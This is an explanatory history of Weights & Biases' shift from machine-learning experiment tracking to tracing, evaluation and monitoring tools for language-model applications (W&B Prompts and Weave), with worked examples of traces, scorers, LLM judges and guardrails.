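# Weights & Biases and its move from experiment tracking to tools for language-model applications, 2023 to 2026

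## What Weights & Biases sold before 2023, and what language models changed

Weights & Biases (W&B) is a San Francisco software company that makes tools for machine learning. Its first product recorded what happened each time somebody trained a model. From April 2023 the company also sold tools to developers who build applications on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, bought the company in May 2025.

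Weights & Biases is named after the numbers that are adjusted when a neural network is trained. A network contains a great many of them, and training is the search for values that make its predictions good. A developer who builds on someone else's finished model never runs that search, so a product designed for it doesn't obviously have much to offer them.

### A robotics project at OpenAI

Lukas Biewald, Chris Van Pelt and Shawn Lewis founded Weights & Biases in 2017, according to the company's *About us* page. Biewald and Van Pelt had spent about ten years on CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, which supplied labelled examples for training models. Lewis had built data tools at Google. Some accounts date the founding to 2018, including *How Lukas Biewald grew Weights & Biases from a side project* (2023), a profile by Insight Partners, one of the company's investors. The company announced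 a $5 million funding round in 2018, according to Tan (2023), in *Weights & Biases*, so the later date may mark its public debut.

Biewald felt that a decade of running a company had left him out of date, so he asked OpenAI for an unpaid internship. Van Pelt described what followed in a 2023 podcast interview, Software Engineering Daily's *Episode 1598*. Biewald was working on a robotic hand that had to pick up arbitrary objects, and he couldn't keep track of his experiments. He had models in folders on his desktop and notes in a separate document. Much of the missing information was already on the computer during training, so software could collect it automatically. Van Pelt wrote a prototype with a small Python library to gather the data and a web page to show it.

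Programmers already had good tools for tracking ordinary code. Version control systems such as Git store every change and show which lines differ between two versions. Biewald explained in a founding essay on the Weights & Biases site why this fails for models. Programmers write code that produces a model, rather than writing the model directly. Even a slight change in the model's behaviour may involve changes to every number inside it, so a line-by-line comparison of two models is meaningless to a human reader. People can instead usefully compare what went into each model (code, data, settings) and how well it performed.

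Weights & Biases tends to trace its product straight back to OpenAI, which supplied the original problem and the first demanding user, but the founders' recollections also give Toyota a part. In Weights & Biases' *Chris, Shawn, and Lukas*, a podcast conversation from November 2021, Van Pelt recalled presenting to OpenAI researchers while half of them looked at their laptops. A week later somebody from the robotics team called with a problem, and Van Pelt and Lewis built the interface the team wanted within days. The team then connected W&B to the library that all its members used to run training code, and the traffic took the website down. In Unusual Ventures' *How Weights & Biases found product-market fit* (2023), however, Biewald said the founders first built experiment tracking in a single week for a contact at Toyota, who wasn't much interested.

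The founders did not know at first what customers would want. Their earliest version was mainly a command-line tool for saving data. Van Pelt added a feature that extracted numbers from the training output and drew a line chart, and Lewis remembered prospective customers ignoring the rest and asking about the chart. This surprised him, since they were programmers who could draw their own. But charts were hard to share. Biewald recalled people using TensorBoard, a charting tool that ran on their own machines, and emailing screenshots to colleagues who couldn't open the original.

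### How experiment tracking works

Weights & Biases calls each recorded execution of a training or evaluation script a run. Its *Experiments overview* lists four steps: start a run, store its settings, log measurements during training, and save the outputs. Users do this by adding a few lines to their existing script.

For example, a team might train a spam classifier, a model that labels each email as spam or legitimate. The team sets aside 1,000 emails for testing, 800 legitimate and 200 spam. It then trains the model three times, changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the model's weights. At the start of each run, the training script stores the learning rate. After each of ten passes through the training data, it logs the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. At the end, it logs the results on the test emails and saves the model.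 The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Run | Learning rate | Loss after pass 1 | Loss after pass 10 | Test accuracy | Legitimate emails blocked | Spam let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 81.0% | 10 | 180 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 97.0% | 24 | 6 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 96.0% | 5 | 35 |

Run A has learned almost nothing, since a program that labeled every email legitimate would score 80%. If the chart of A's loss also jumps up and down from pass to pass, the learning rate is probably too high and each correction overshoots. Run B has the best accuracy, and a team that looked only at accuracy would pick it.

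But B blocks 24 legitimate emails and C blocks five. For a business that loses money whenever it misses a customer's message, C may well be the better model despite its lower score. If C's loss was still falling at the tenth pass, the obvious next experiment is to train it for longer. Van Pelt said of real projects that moving from 96% to 97% isn't reason enough to ship a model, because the new errors may fall on the cases that matter most, so somebody has to look at the examples.

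A careful person could do all of this with a spreadsheet. The record is most useful when there are hundreds of runs, several people, or a gap of six months. In Weights & Biases' *Why Experiment Tracking is Crucial to OpenAI*, a promotional customer interview, an OpenAI user described repeatedly comparing new results with old baselines, which is possible only if the old runs have been kept. W&B also saves the source code and the arguments that the user passed to the script, so a colleague can run it again. Repeating a run exactly is harder because training involves random choices. Van Pelt noted that developers still have to control these themselves, for instance by fixing the seed from which the computer generates its random numbers.

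The company built further products around this core.

- **Sweeps** automate the search for good settings: the user lists candidate values and a goal, such as the two learning rates and "maximise validation accuracy" in the example from the Kempner Institute's *Weights & Biases* handbook page, and the software tries the combinations.
- **Artifacts**, a new tool when Biewald discussed it in TWIML AI's *The Whys and Hows of Managing Machine Learning Artifacts with Lukas Biewald* (2020), keep versions of the datasets and models that go into and come out of runs, so that a team can trace a model back to the data that produced it.
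- **Tables**, which Anyscale (2021) described in June of that year, hold individual predictions that users can sort and query, and would let the spam team read the 24 blocked emails.
- **Reports** combine charts from runs with written notes on a page that colleagues can read and comment on.

This kind of work is called MLOps, which covers the tools and routines for training, deploying and maintaining machine-learning models. The name is modeled on DevOps, the practices software teams use to release and maintain ordinary programs. W&B never tried to sell tools for all of it. Biewald told Unusual Ventures that the company had stayed out of infrastructure, the machines and systems on which models run, and that it would lose any comparison based on a checklist of features. He wanted to please one group, ML practitioners, whom he defined as people whose job is building and deploying machine-learning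 models.

### When the model arrives finished

By early 2023 a developer could get useful results without training a model. OpenAI, Cohere and other companies offered their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. To filter spam, the developer could write an instruction in English, known as a prompt, and send it to the model with each email. Biewald told VentureBeat in April 2023 that sentiment analysis, which means sorting text by whether it is positive or negative, could once take a data scientist considerable time but now often took only the right prompt.

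The industry coined the term LLMOps for the same kind of operational work on applications built on large language models, often models that the developer did not train. LLMOps overlaps with MLOps because some of these developers fine-tune a model, training it a little further on their own data, and still have to watch a loss and choose learning rates. But Biewald said prompting alone was the most popular way to use the models at the time.

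Much of the spam table doesn't apply to a developer who only writes prompts. The provider has already trained the model, so the developer sets no learning rate and has no training loss to plot. The developer can change the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, and the context, meaning any other text sent with the request, such as past emails or a page from a company manual. These choices need to be recorded, just as learning rates did. A small change in wording can alter the results a great deal, and a developer who has tried forty prompts won't remember them all, just as Biewald didn't remember all his models.

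Accuracy is still a usable measure for spam filtering. Van Pelt pointed out that an LLM can act as a classifier, since the developer knows the permitted labels and can check whether the right one appears in the answer. But he thought the more interesting tasks were usually much more nuanced. Suppose the team now asks the model to draft replies to the legitimate emails. Two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common, so a word-for-word comparison with a reference answer would fail almost every draft. A draft may also be accurate but rambling, or concise but wrong about the refund date. Van Pelt named conciseness and correctness as typical measures and admitted that they are hard to define mathematically. He still thought developers needed them, because without a stable way to compare versions they can't tell whether a change has made the application worse.

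The same request can also produce different answers. An LLM builds its text piece by piece, choosing each time among likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A low temperature makes answers much more repeatable, so Van Pelt overstated the problem when he told Software Engineering Daily that with temperature in play a model would "literally never" repeat itself. His practical advice that the measure of quality has to tolerate harmless differences in wording is still sound. Because answers vary, one good answer in a demonstration is weak evidence, and a developer learns more by running many examples and scoring them all.

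Machine-learning engineers had dealt with uncertain outputs for years. Van Pelt contrasted their work with ordinary programming, where a piece of logic is either right or has a bug. A trained model is right with some probability, so its makers expect some errors and plan for them. A classifier also reports how confident it is, so a program can pass doubtful cases to a person, but a fluent paragraph from an LLM shows no such sign of doubt. LLMs brought the problem to a much larger group of programmers whose testing habits assumed that the same input gives the same output. Talk Python, a podcast for Python programmers, recommended that they adapt test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before the code, to writing prompts.

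### Researchers and ordinary developers

In the same 2023 interview, Van Pelt said the founders had designed W&B for researchers, people who had studied machine learning and wanted the latest methods. He called the result "very math heavy". A researcher might be glad to write up a novel loss function in a W&B report, but a software developer who calls a model through an API has none to write up. Van Pelt thought such developers wanted clean interfaces and a lightweight library that helped them get their work done.

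"The core problems are the same," he said. Two of them, he said, were evaluating models and keeping track of what developers had tried, which now meant prompts and chains. A chain is a sequence of model calls and other steps in which each step's output feeds the next.

This view was convenient for a company with an existing product to extend, but the spam example supports much of it. Saving the settings, holding the test examples fixed, comparing versions and reading the individual failures all make sense whether a team is testing a learning rate or a prompt. The resemblance is weaker for chains. A training run yields curves that a team can read at a glance. When a chain looks up a customer's order, summarises it and drafts a reply, and the reply is wrong, the fault could lie in any of those steps, and a chart of average scores won't show which one. The developer needs to see each step's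 input and output for that one email. W&B Prompts, announced in April 2023, was the company's first attempt to provide this.

W&B had a commercial reason to move into tools for language-model applications. Van Pelt said that the company worked with many of the companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, but that he didn't expect their number to grow substantially. He expected more companies to build on existing open models, though he added that he could very well be wrong. He thought the broad group of developers using such models would keep growing.

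Biewald responded to the change partly by broadening his definition of a machine-learning (ML) practitioner. When the company raised $45 million in February 2021, he described its mission in *Weights & Biases Raises $45M To Build Better Tools for ML Practitioners* as building great tools for those practitioners. In April 2023, he told a user meetup that every software developer, and maybe every person, could now be one. He was more cautious two months later in the Unusual Ventures interview, saying that software developers expanded the company's intended user base but had different needs and somewhat different backgrounds. He said he would be "all in" on LLMs if he were starting the company again, although he saw few applications in production yet and thought it unclear what tools they would require.

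## W&B Prompts, the first product for language-model applications

On 20 April 2023, Weights & Biases announced W&B Prompts, a suite of tools for tracing, debugging and testing applications built on large language models. According to its press release (Weights & Biases, 2023), the company designed the suite for "Prompt Engineers", people who write and refine instructions for a model, and made it available to all its users.

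At the launch, Biewald argued that almost anyone could now be a machine-learning practitioner because people could apply models to real problems "without needing a lot of training", VentureBeat reported. That was true of getting a first answer from a model, but it still takes skill to judge whether the answers are good and work out why a bad one went wrong. Prompts was meant to help with both tasks.

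Weights & Biases wrote in *Introducing W&B Prompts* that prompt engineers debug the program around a model, whereas its earlier customers debugged the training. Some of the new features were small, such as displaying the differences between two pieces of text in W&B Tables. Line-by-line comparison is useless for trained models but works on prompts because they are ordinary text.

Weights & Biases announced the "launch" of Prompts again on 10 August 2023, in a press release about a funding round. It described Prompts as a tool for understanding every step of an LLM program, a description that also fits the April version. VentureBeat called the April version an initial release and reported that the update could log all of a user's requests to a model. April is the better launch date because users already had the product by then.

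### Following one failed question

LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to a user's own documents, published a demonstration of Prompts in which the application gives a wrong answer. The code in LlamaIndex's *Wandb Callback Handler* loads an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham and runs a query about what the author did growing up. The essay opens with the stories and programs Graham wrote before college, but the application answered, "The text does not provide information on what the author did growing up."

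The application searches the essay for relevant passages, puts them in a prompt with the question, and sends the prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. The demonstration logged the following steps to W&B. Indented steps ran inside the step above them.

| Step | Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.70 | The whole job, from question to answer |
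| – Retrieve | 0.81 | The application searches for relevant passages |
| – – Embedding | 0.80 | A model turns the question into numbers, for comparison with those of each passage |
| – Synthesize | 1.89 | The application builds the prompt and obtains an answer |
| – – LLM | 1.84 | GPT-4 writes the answer |

Weights & Biases' *Prompts for LLMs* describes the product's three views of such a record. The developer would start with the Trace Table, which has one row for each execution of the chain. Each row gives the input, the output, the steps, whether the chain ran successfully, and any error message. The Graham question would appear there as a success because every step ran and returned something, so only a person who read the answer and knew the essay would see a problem.

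Clicking on the row opens the Trace Timeline, which lays out the steps and shows the inputs and outputs of whichever one the developer selects. The developer can check the retrieved passages first. If none of them mentions Graham's youth, the search failed and GPT-4's answer was reasonable, so the developer might retrieve more passages or divide the essay differently. If the right passage is there, the developer can check whether it was cut off in the prompt or surrounded by confusing instructions. If the prompt is sound too, the model is at fault. LlamaIndex published only the timings and the answer, so the cause of this failure remains unknown. The call to GPT-4 took more than two thirds of the total time, so a developer who wanted a faster application would start there.

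The third view, Model Architecture, shows the chain's components and the settings of each, such as the choice of model and the temperature. This helps when a question that worked last week fails today and somebody may have changed a setting. Weights & Biases' *Prompts Quickstart* lists this view for users of LangChain, a popular library for building chains, but mentions only the table and timeline for LlamaIndex. LlamaIndex users could, however, save the searchable version of their documents as a W&B Artifact, then check what the application had been searching when it gave a bad answer.

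Crashes were much easier to find than wrong answers. The quickstart deliberately causes a crash by repeating "How do I boil an egg?" 10,000 times in a single request. The code then records an error status, the error message and an empty response, and the timeline outlines the failed step in red. Adam McCabe, a customer quoted on a Weights & Biases marketing page, praised this use: "I can see which step in the chain broke and why." The timeline did not outline fluent wrong answers in red, so somebody had to notice such an answer before Prompts could shorten the investigation.

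Traces are even more useful for agents, programs in which the model chooses the next step. In a test project from October 2023, Weights & Biases asked an agent arithmetic questions. The table shows that the agent used its calculator once for one question and twice for another. In one trace, the calculator took 1,889 milliseconds, of which 1,888 were spent on another language-model call inside the calculator. Without the trace, a developer might have assumed that the calculator was ordinary, fast code and looked for the delay elsewhere.

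### How the steps reached W&B

Prompts stored each step as a span, a record with a name, a type, start and end times, a status, and the step's inputs and outputs. Developers who had written their own chain also had to write code that created each span and attached it to its parent. The quickstart uses dozens of lines to do this for an agent with one model call and a simulated calculator.

The integrations removed most of that work. LangChain users only had to set one environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the system it runs on. LangChain then passed its records of each execution to a W&B tracer running inside the application. LangChain's source code labels this tracer a beta. The tracer removes API keys, the passwords for paid services, from the configuration it saves. If it can't convert a record into a trace, it prints a warning and skips that record, and the application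 keeps running.

Developers who called OpenAI directly could use a separate logger by importing a function and calling it once, as Weights & Biases' *Autologgers for LLM API Powered Applications with W&B Prompts* explains. The logger saved every request and response with the model's name, the time taken and the number of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually charge. Similar loggers existed for Cohere and Hugging Face. These logs were enough for an application with a single model call, but the Graham example also needed a record of the search.

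The company released a second library for web developers, who often work in JavaScript rather than Python. It could trace chains built with LangChain's JavaScript version, but Weights & Biases' *JavaScript Library* describes it as a beta that lacked much of the Python library's functionality, including Tables. On the company's forum, benjaminrigby reported in *Error installing @wandb/sdk* that the library wouldn't install alongside the latest LangChain, and staff released two new versions in response. Another user wrote in *Using Prompts & LangChain for non-agent use cases* that they couldn't get a trace showing the model architecture for a chain simpler than the quickstart's agent. Two complaints are weak evidence of most users' experience, but they illustrate the risk of depending on other people's fast-changing libraries.

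### Testing prompts with OpenAI Evals

A trace helps users understand a single answer. To score many answers at once, the company used W&B Launch to run OpenAI Evals, a public collection of tests. Launch packages a job with the software it needs and sends it to a machine, so the user doesn't have to install anything.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Evals Demo* describes the procedure. The user chose a preset test, optionally substituted a different prompt or dataset, picked a job queue, and pressed a button. W&B then produced a table of prompts and responses and a report with scores, costs and a chart of performance across versions of the test. The company advertised this as "one click", though even in April it took several steps. A January 2024 update told users to create their own queue instead of using the shared one in the original instructions.

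The larger difficulty was finding a useful test. A preset test of Japanese translation won't show whether an application can answer questions about Graham's essay. The report included instructions for creating a custom test, but someone still had to write the questions and decide what counted as a correct answer. Prompts automated running the tests, which is the easier part. Weights & Biases now offers a newer version of the idea that lets users run benchmarks on hosted models and publish the results as a leaderboard.

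### Watching applications in use

On 7 June 2023 Weights & Biases announced W&B Production Monitoring, for models already serving users, and promised alerts, user feedback, and help in finding the causes of data drift. SiliconANGLE's *Weights & Biases streamlines AI development and monitoring with new tools* (2023) reported that the product was generally available, but Weights & Biases' documentation page *Production monitoring* calls it a preview under active development. A developer added one line above a function, and the software recorded that function's inputs, outputs, delays and errors.

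Data drift occurs when the data a model receives in use starts to differ from its training data. A spam filter trained on last year's emails gets worse as spammers change their methods, and its owner can watch the error rate rise. Shawn Lewis, the company's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that generated text has no equivalent measure. No single number can show that a model has become worse at helping people write articles. Lewis proposed measuring behaviour instead, such as how many of the model's suggestions writers accept and how long they take to get a good result. These measures are sensible but need interpretation, since writers may also accept more suggestions because they have stopped checking them.

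Van Pelt told Software Engineering Daily that the company had also built a proxy, a server that sits between an application and OpenAI's API. OpenAI's library reads the address for its requests from an environment variable, so an engineer could send requests through the proxy by changing that variable, without changing the application's code. The proxy forwarded each request to OpenAI and logged the data. It also worked with other providers that had copied OpenAI's request format.

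By October 2023, Weights & Biases' *W&B Prompts Bookmarks* listed monitoring as part of Prompts and offered a Python client as the alternative to the proxy. That month, OpenAI (2023) published a guide to the client, *OpenAI API Monitoring with Weights & Biases Weave*. One example uses twelve requests to test three system prompts, which set a model's general manner, by having the model explain two equations to two kinds of reader. The client labels each request with its system prompt, so a dashboard can compare the prompts' cost and speed. The example does not score the explanations for correctness.

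On 30 November the company announced the service again under the name LLM Monitoring. Weights & Biases (2023) listed cost, tokens, delay, throughput and errors, with breakdowns by user, team or prompt. Van Pelt had earlier made a broader pitch, saying companies wanted to know how much they were spending, which teams used the models most, whether personal data was leaking, and whether models were hallucinating, or stating things that weren't true.

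Tracking spending was the strongest of these selling points, because providers charge by use and a small change can be expensive. If a developer pastes a manual into every prompt and each request grows from 500 tokens to 5,000, an application handling 10,000 requests a day uses an extra 45 million tokens daily. A log organized by team shows which team's requests added them.

Personal data worried companies for legal as well as commercial reasons. Van Pelt's interviewer, Sean Falconer, mentioned Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and the firms that had restricted access for fear of leaking their own secrets. A log of all prompts lets a company search for customers' details, though usually after the details have left the company. It also gives W&B a second copy of them. The November announcement included no detector for personal data or hallucination. In June, Lewis had said that monitoring might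 not establish that a hallucination had happened but would give people the information to judge for themselves.

### Linus Lee's doubts about prompt tools

Seven weeks before Prompts launched, the engineer Linus Lee published *There are so many "Prompt-Ops" tools and I'm sold on none* (2023). The online publication Every later described him as a research engineer working on AI at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Lee had talked to many founders of companies selling tools for language-model developers but hadn't found a product he wanted to adopt, "let alone pay for". Most seemed to him better suited to hobby projects than to products with real users, though he acknowledged that he might not be the intended customer.

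Lee complained that the tools assumed an application was built around a chain of model calls. Most existing software isn't built that way, and its developers want to call a model occasionally from code they already have. Prompts handled this fairly well because it recorded applications without requiring them to be built a particular way, and the OpenAI logger worked for a single call within an older program. But its main views were still designed around chains, and developers with unusual chains had to create the spans by hand.

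He also objected to tools that sit between users and the model provider, which adds delay and a security risk. The April version of Prompts avoided this because its tracer ran inside the application and requests went straight to OpenAI. The later proxy was the kind of tool Lee objected to. The company had a fair reason to offer it, since it is easier to make twenty teams change one setting than add new code. Developers who shared Lee's worry could use the Python client.

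Above all, Lee wanted reliable evaluations that were easy to run and interpret. He had seen no rigorous measurement and no better way to read outputs than "a giant spreadsheet". He suggested a map that grouped a model's outputs by type of error. Prompts provided some real measurement through OpenAI Evals, at least for teams willing to write their own tests. For reading outputs, it offered W&B Tables, which was still a spreadsheet, though a good one.

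Lee also wanted to keep prompts under version control with the rest of the code and to reuse pieces of prompt logic across an application. W&B Prompts kept a history of the prompts developers had run, which helps in reconstructing an experiment, but Lee had wanted something closer to a tool that continuously saved each change to the project's code repository, where colleagues could review it like any other edit. For reusable prompt logic, developers still had to write their own or use libraries such as LangChain.

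## Weave, and how it replaced Prompts

Weights & Biases has used the name Weave for two different products. The first, released in June 2023 alongside Production Monitoring, was a toolkit for building interactive data displays. Shawn Lewis told VentureBeat that he had spent two and a half years on it. The company had already used it to build W&B Prompts. The second, announced in April 2024, records and tests applications built on language models.

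The two products called Weave are easy to confuse because the later one inherited the earlier one's code repository as well as its name. Weights & Biases warned contributors on the repository's front page, *Weave*, that much of the code belonged to the "Weave engine" and "Weave boards", which it had "put on pause" to work on tracing and evaluations. OpenAI's October 2023 guide to monitoring with Weave covers the older software.

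Weights & Biases (2024) announced Weave on 18 April, two days short of a year after Prompts. Weave was aimed at software developers rather than the machine-learning practitioners the company had first served. The press release quotes Jonathan Whitaker, a researcher at Answer.AI, who wanted something lightweight "rather than a tool that imposes a new workflow". Companies choose flattering quotations, but Whitaker's wish is close to Linus Lee's complaint about prompt tools, and Weave's design partly meets it.

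### Recording a function

To record a Python program with Weave, a developer adds the command `weave.init("project-name")`, which connects the program to a W&B project and turns recording on. The developer also places `@weave.op` directly above each function that Weave should record. This line is a decorator, which adds behaviour to a function without changing the code inside it.

In a small example on the repository's front page, a main function passes 3 to a second function, which adds nine, then passes the resulting 12 to a third, which doubles it, and returns 24. With all three functions decorated, Weave stores a call for each. According to Weights & Biases' *Understand Ops, Calls, and Traces*, each call holds the inputs, the output, the timing, any error, and its place in the tree of calls. The whole tree is called a trace. Developers with their own chains had to build this tree by hand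 in Prompts, span by span, whereas Weave builds it from the way the functions call each other.

Weave also saves each function's code. If the developer edits a function and runs it again, Weave creates a new version and files the new calls under it, so a colleague can find the code that produced a particular answer. W&B had long done this for training scripts.

A prompt written inside a function is saved with the rest of the code, but it is hard to search for there. Weights & Biases' launch article, *Weave*, recommends moving the prompt into a named field of an object, so that a developer can find every call whose prompt contained a given word. The company's *Prompts* describes the special objects for prompts that it added later. Publishing new wording under an existing name creates a new version and keeps the previous ones, so the developer can compare them.

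Developers can limit what Weave records. Without `weave.init`, a decorated function runs normally and Weave records nothing. Developers can also record only a fraction of the calls to a frequently called function, or write code to remove sensitive data from inputs and outputs before logging. Removing this data can reduce the customer details that W&B holds as another copy.

Weave's basic syntax has hardly changed. In May 2024 Weights & Biases' *Ops* used `@weave.op()`, and current documentation uses it both with and without the brackets. Two snippets in the launch article contain errors and won't run as printed, so the current pages are a better source for newcomers to copy from.

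### Three sentences and two cats

An evaluation in Weave combines a dataset, an application and one or more scorers. The dataset is a list of examples with named fields. Weave runs the application on each example, then passes the output to every scorer, along with any fields the scorer requests by name, such as the expected answer. Weights & Biases' *Scoring overview* explains that the final summary averages numerical scores, gives the count and fraction of true values for true-or-false scores, and ignores text.

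The company's launch example asks OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to return only the name of the first person in each of three sentences. The scorer checks whether each answer exactly matches the expected one. Weights & Biases reported that the model was "also extracting the names of cats". If its answers for the other two sentences matched exactly, the results were as follows.

| Sentence | Expected | Answer | Match |
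|---|---|---|---|
| The first person to land on the moon was Neil Armstrong. | Neil Armstrong | Neil Armstrong | Yes |
| There were three of them: Kara, Frank, and Shaun | Kara | Kara | Yes |
| There are two cats: Jimbob, and Zelda. | None | Jimbob | No |

The score is two out of three, or 67%. No change to the prompt can raise it, although the company thought that "a little bit of prompt engineering" should fix the problem. The expected answer in the third row is `None`, Python's special value for the absence of anything, but the application returns the model's reply as text. Python does not treat the text "None" as equal to that value, and an empty reply would fail too.

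Suppose the developer tells the model to reply "None" when a sentence mentions no person, and the model obeys. The developer could also change the scorer to accept that word when no name is expected. The four combinations give these scores:

| Prompt | Scorer | Third answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Jimbob | 2/3 |
| Revised | Original | "None" | 2/3 |
| Original | Revised | Jimbob | 2/3 |
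| Revised | Revised | "None" | 3/3 |

A developer who changed only the prompt would see no improvement and might throw away a prompt that worked. The developer could spot the mistake by reading the third answer, then fix it by changing the scorer or by making the application convert the word "None" into the special value. The second fix is probably better if other code depends on the result.

Changing the scorer changes what counts as success without improving the application. Sometimes the change is justified, since the original scorer would reject "Neil Armstrong." because of the full stop. But a scorer that accepted any answer containing the expected name would pass "Kara, Frank, and Shaun", although the prompt asked for one name. After changing a scorer, the developer has to rerun the old version of the application with the new scorer before comparing it with a later version.

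The launch scorer also needs updating for the current software. It calls the model's answer `prediction` and returns a bare true or false. Weights & Biases now requires the name `output`, having used `model_output` in between, and a scorer must return its result with a label:

```python
@weave.op
def score_match(expected, output):
    return {"match": expected == output}
```

Weights & Biases' current tutorial, *Build an evaluation*, has a similar problem. It has a model extract the names of imaginary fruits, again from three sentences. One sentence begins with "Pounits", but the expected answer is "pounits" in lower case, so a model that copies the word exactly will fail that example.

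### How far to trust a score

Even a perfect score on three sentences is weak evidence that an application is accurate. An application that is right 70% of the time will get all three right about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), and one that is right only 37% of the time still has a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. With 100 examples, an application needs to be right about 97% of the time to have that same chance. A team that wants to rule out mediocre performance needs far more examples than the tutorials use.

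This arithmetic assumes that the examples are a random sample of what users will send. Test sets often aren't random, and Weights & Biases notes that developers tend to fill them with past failures. Such a set is useful for checking that an old bug hasn't come back, but its score doesn't estimate how often the application works. After a developer rewrites the prompt to pass the cat sentence, it may handle cats but still fail on dogs, or on ships named after people, so the developer needs new sentences to find out.

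Weave can run each example several times, which shows how much the model's answers vary. Running three sentences three times each would give nine results, but the developer still wouldn't learn from them how the model handles a fourth sentence.

For open-ended tasks such as drafting emails, where exact matching fails, a Weave scorer can send the output to another language model for evaluation, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. One sample prompt in Weights & Biases' guide to scoring calls for a single rating of a summary's accuracy, completeness and conciseness, from 1 to 10, with reasons. A 6 could mean that the summary is wrong or merely too long, so separate ratings would be more useful. Another sample prompt calls only for an evaluation of whether the summary "is good", without defining "good".

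A judge can also report the right total while getting many individual cases wrong. If 20 of 100 email drafts are bad, and the judge catches 12 of those but wrongly rejects 8 good ones, it correctly reports that 20% are bad but has misjudged 16 drafts. To discover this, somebody has to label a sample by hand and compare each label with the judge's verdict. Weights & Biases acknowledged in December 2024 that model judges also need human feedback, especially for matters such as style and tone. Weave collects ratings and comments from users, and lets a team design a form for its own experts to fill in.

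### The slow exit of Prompts

Weave covered most of what Prompts did, but Weights & Biases did not withdraw Prompts immediately. In May 2024, a month after Weave launched, the company's documentation still presented Prompts, with its trace table and timeline, as the suite for building language-model applications.

The clearest sign that Prompts was being replaced came from LangChain, whose users had been among the easiest for Prompts to serve. Version 0.3.8 of LangChain's community package, from November 2024, includes a change listed as "warn deprecate the tracer", which means warning users to stop relying on the tracer while it still works. *Commit Graph*, a copy of LangChain's code history on git.blob42.xyz, dates the previous version to 12 November, so the warning reached users after that.

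A change to LangChain's *community* package deprecated the W&B tracer in favour of the new WeaveTracer, according to the note attached to the change. The note lists parambharat as the contributor, and the same username owns the demonstration project in W&B's guide to LangChain, so the change probably came from W&B's side. Anyone who starts the old tracer now gets a message recommending WeaveTracer as "more flexible and powerful", according to LangChain's published source code.

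In May 2026 LangChain's documentation still listed the old tracing route first, ahead of Weave and with no warning. It marked an even older W&B tool as deprecated, but sent that tool's users to the old tracing route. The confusion should end soon, because LangChain (2026) announced with a release on 22 May that it is winding down the whole community package. In Weave, calling `weave.init` is enough to start recording LangChain automatically, though Weights & Biases' *LangChain* describes a known fault in which steps that run asynchronously, so that one can start before another finishes, may appear in the wrong order.

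Weights & Biases does not appear to have published a retirement notice for Prompts. The company now uses the name for the page in Weave where developers find saved versions of their prompts. The LangChain warning dates the replacement of one important integration to November 2024, but the product as a whole has no clear end date.

### What shipped in December 2024

On 2 December 2024, at Amazon's re:Invent conference, Weights & Biases announced that Weave was generally available. People could already use Weave by then, since the April article had used the phrase "public availability". The December release offered it to businesses on W&B's shared cloud or, for customers with stricter security needs, on a separate Amazon cloud. The release included evaluations with leaderboards, tracing for images and audio as well as text, ready-made scorers, and a playground for trying prompts without writing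 code.

The press release called this a "complete" toolkit that included monitoring and guardrails, but it also said that guardrails and online evaluations (the scoring of live traffic) would come in the first quarter of 2025. Four days later, Weights & Biases' *W&B Weave newsletter* (2024) described both as "currently in preview". The two accounts conflict, although some customers may have had early access.

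| Feature | Promise on 2 December 2024 | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Preview in the first quarter of 2025 | 19 February 2025 |
| Online evaluations | Available in the first quarter of 2025 | 18 June 2025 |

Guardrails check an input or output while the user waits. In the example from Weights & Biases' *Introducing Weave Guardrails*, the application generates an answer, runs a scorer for toxic language, and returns a refusal if the answer fails. Other scorers check for personal data, bias and hallucinations, which the company's 2023 monitoring service had no detectors for. Several use small models that run on the customer's own machines. The developer must write the code that handles a failed check. Every check adds delay, so Weights & Biases advises keeping guardrails simple and fast.

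Online evaluations run after the application has sent its answer. Weights & Biases' *Ship AI with confidence* explains that a user chooses which live traces to score, by random sampling or by filters such as the model version, and writes instructions for a judge. The judge runs on W&B's servers, so it doesn't slow the application. The team can add low-scoring traces to its test set. The feature was nearly three months late and reached customers on separate clouds in July, according to Weights & Biases' *0.71.x* (2025).

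Sampling saves money but misses rare faults. If an application handles 10,000 requests a day and the team samples 5% of them, the judge scores 500. A fault that affects one request in a thousand happens ten times a day but appears in the sample only once every two days on average, and the judge may still fail to recognise it. Live requests also come without expected answers. In a demonstration in Weights & Biases' *Set up custom monitors*, the judge is given a true fact and checks whether a second statement agrees with it. That is much easier than judging an answer to a customer's question without being given the facts.

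### From functions to agents

In July 2024, Weights & Biases listed agents in the Weave documentation only as "[soon]". By May 2026, the description of Weights & Biases' *weave 0.54.1* package called Weave a toolkit "for tracing and evaluating AI agents" and listed agents ahead of ordinary functions.

Developers could already decorate the functions inside an agent and get a trace of each reply. But some mistakes are visible only across a whole conversation. A support agent might look up the wrong order in its first reply, then give the correct delivery date for that order two replies later, and the trace of the later reply would show no error. Weave therefore groups the traces from one conversation into a thread, so that a person or an LLM judge can examine the whole conversation.

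The company added agent features to Weave gradually. In July 2025 it connected Weave to AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. Release notes from Weights & Biases (2026) show that by October 2025 users could more easily see which tools an agent had called during a conversation. Teams that train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards, could also view Weave traces beside their training charts. In March 2026 Weave began to display the work of agents built on Anthropic's Claude as a chat. By August, users could search and filter conversations, see where errors occurred, and open the detailed record of a step from within a conversation. These dates are for the versions of W&B that run on customers' own servers or separate clouds, and users of the shared cloud may have had some features earlier.

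Weave's agent tracing is now built on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. Weights & Biases' *What is Weave?* explains that if a team's agent already produces records in this format, the team can send them to Weave without rewriting anything. Weave also records some popular agents, including Claude Code, automatically. The open format should also make it easier to leave for a competitor, since the team's code is not tied to W&B.

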